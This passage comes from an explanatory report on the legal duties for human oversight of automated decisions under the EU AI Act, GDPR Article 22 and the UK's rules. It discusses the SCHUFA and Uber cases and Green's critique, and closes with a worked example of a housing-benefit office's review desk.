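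The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't define support, but a reviewer with about a minute per scan, as in the screening clinic after it lowered its threshold, surely doesn't have enough. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

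#### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces, which have jailed innocent people because of mistaken matches, may therefore be exempt.

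The second person adds more when the two judgements are more independent. In the earlier face-search example, one officer's check raised the probability of a correct match from 5% to only 9%. A second, equally good officer would raise it to 17% if the two made unrelated mistakes, but would leave it at 9% if the same lookalikes fooled both.

Article 26 adds a rule with no exception for proportionality. When police search recorded images for a suspect, they can't base a decision that harms the person legally solely on the match. This resembles the Kentucky arrest ruling described earlier. Police also need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours at the latest, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption would probably cover a search like the one that produced Angela Lipps's name.

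#### When the duties start

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

| System | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, policing and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
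| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a change |

A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool indefinitely without these duties, as long as nobody changes its design significantly. The amendment also weakened a training duty that already applied. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations no longer have to ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy, but only have to take measures to support its development.

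### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

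The leading case on what "solely" means is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it described its methods in broad terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

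The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If the bank's final step alone had counted as the decision, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

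The ruling concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle cases where the classifier and the reviewer belong to the same organisation. But it makes it risky to rely on a final human review that almost never changes the result.

A reviewer who often agrees with a classifier may still be checking its outputs carefully, since a very accurate classifier leaves little to correct. If courts treated frequent agreement alone as proof of inadequate review, they would encourage reviewers to override correct outputs just to look independent. Courts would do better to ask what reviewers examined before they agreed.

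#### The Uber fine

The decision against Uber depended partly on when human review takes place. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports the finding of a "complete absence of human intervention".

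Uber has appealed. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Even if both points are true, they don't rebut the finding about temporary suspensions, during which drivers couldn't earn money through Uber. An organisation that involves a person only in the permanent decision may be doing so too late.

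### The United Kingdom's test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that on 5 February 2026 the UK replaced a general prohibition on automated decisions with a system that permits them with safeguards. Restrictions remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The UK's rules for police data, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same test.

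ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, explains what makes involvement meaningful. The reviewer should:

1. Assess the case before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it.
2. Have real influence over the outcome, with the authority to alter it.
3. Understand the system's logic, limitations and risks.
4. Consider the relevant data behind the output.

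Under the guidance, these criteria apply to every decision, and organisations should record how the person was involved. The guidance isn't final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code will follow. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

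### When a sign-off doesn't count

The last row of the table comes from the ICO's 2019 position, as reported in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The other rows follow from the draft guidance.

| What the person does | Meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|
| Reviews a worker's attendance data, then decides whether to issue a warning | Yes |
| Designs the system, or only enters the data | No |
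| Checks an occasional sample of decisions | Not for the decisions left unchecked |
| Looks at a case only if the customer complains | No |
| Reads the file but has no authority to change the result | No |
| Routinely agrees and can't show that they assessed the cases | Possibly not |

These rules affect which outputs to review. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy let GPT-4o decide about 54% of statements alone. If a benefits office divided its applications that way, more than half of its decisions would be solely automated, however carefully people reviewed the rest. The rules can also apply when a system clears someone automatically, because the ICO's examples of decisions with legal effects include approving a benefit as well as refusing one.

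A sample check is still a good way to measure errors. It just doesn't turn the unchecked decisions into human ones.

### Green's objection

Green (2021), a public policy scholar, argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms are meant to protect the public but depend on people doing something they can't do. Oversight then legitimises flawed tools and makes them easier to adopt, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person has the last word. It also lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm these tools cause.

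Green would replace this with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if they were approved.

Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports the objection, including the pooled experiments and Angelova and colleagues' study of judges' overrides. Workload makes oversight harder still. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

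Green's demand for evidence about the particular setting seems right, because oversight works in some settings but not others. Review improved the sorting of bird photographs, and child welfare workers in Allegheny County were warier of faulty risk scores. Given these results, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes further than Green and is too strong in objecting that there is "no evidence that it actually works".

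Small towns would struggle to meet this demand, however, because they couldn't easily arrange a trial large enough to detect a modest difference in accuracy. Towns that use the same tool could share a trial if their cases and staff are similar. Delay would also lead to more mistakes if officials working without the tool make more of them than the tool would.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Accuracy is one reason to involve a person, and another is that someone has to be accountable for the decision. The GDPR makes the organisation that controls the data responsible for complying with it and for proving that it complies. This only partly answers Green's argument, because the organisation can still blame a reviewer who had a minute per case and no say over the threshold, even though it remains legally responsible.

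Appeals are a better reply because a person who contests a decision can bring evidence that the reviewer never had, so the reviewer doesn't have to spot the error unaided. Alain Vizcay Osorio's case ended after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. But appeals help only people who know about the decision and can challenge it in time, and Lipps spent months in custody before anyone checked her bank records. Appeals also catch few errors in a person's favour, since hardly anyone appeals against those, and a right to appeal doesn't require a human to review every case before the decision.

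The remaining argument for human review is that a person can handle cases the classifier's designers did not foresee. Article 14 reflects this by requiring that overseers be able to notice unexpected performance and disregard the output. In Allegheny County, a trial run before the technical fault would not have shown how useful the workers would be when it happened. This is a limit of Green's proposal, since an agency can't test in advance for every kind of failure. However, the workers had information besides the score, and reviewers who see only the score may not notice such a fault.

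An agency still has to produce evidence. It can count how many appeals succeed and run drills with deliberately faulty scores to see whether staff notice them.

### A benefits office's review desk

Suppose a city in the EU buys a new classifier for its housing-benefit office in 2028. Each week it scores 400 applications and flags 60 as probably ineligible. Officers decide the flagged applications, and the system approves the other 340 without anyone reading them.

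The AI Act lists eligibility for essential public benefits among its uses, so Articles 14 and 26 apply from the first day. The two-person rule doesn't apply, because the system doesn't identify people by their face or body. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions with legal effects, including approvals, so it applies to the 340 approvals. The office needs either a law that authorises automatic approval, with safeguards, or a person to assess those applications.

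Two officers each have ten hours a week for the flags, which gives them 20 minutes per application. The office would have to document the following:

| Record | Legal basis | What wouldn't be enough |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment of whom the tool affects, the risks, the oversight measures and the response if harm occurs | AI Act, Article 27 | Writing it after the launch |
| The system's registration in the EU database | AI Act, Article 26 | Assuming that the vendor registered it |
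| Each officer's training, hours and authority to approve a flagged application | AI Act, Article 26 | An organisation chart |
| For each flag, the classifier's version and score, what the officer opened, the decision and the reasons | GDPR, to show that a person assessed the case | A ticked box marked "reviewed" |
| Notices telling applicants about the tool | AI Act, Article 26 | A general statement that the office uses technology |
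| Monitoring results, and who can suspend the tool | AI Act, Article 26 | A plan to ask the vendor if something goes wrong |

Public bodies must complete the assessment in the top row before first use, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many teams have only an organisation chart as evidence of their oversight. The case record draws on Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, which asks whether an organisation could show, six months after a decision, what the reviewer saw when making it.

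The office must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but that may be too short. If it refuses an application in January and the applicant can appeal until September, it should keep the log until the appeal is over. The GDPR doesn't allow it to keep personal data longer than necessary, so it should record why it chose the retention period.

In its first year, the office's officers review 3,000 flagged applications and refuse 2,910, or 97%. That rate could be right if the classifier is very accurate. The office then has a second officer judge 300 of the flagged applications blind, mixed in with ordinary ones, and finds that only 85% should have been refused. The gap of 12 percentage points implies about 360 wrongful refusals in the year, with a margin of error that runs from roughly 240 to 480.

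According to the log, officers also typically spent 40 seconds on a flag and seldom opened the applicant's documents. The office would struggle to prove that a person had assessed those applications, so a court could treat the refusals as solely automated. The refusals would then be unlawful, even the correct ones, unless a law authorised automatic refusals. The office should suspend the tool and re-examine all 2,910 refusals, because the sample can't be used to identify which refusals outside it were wrong.
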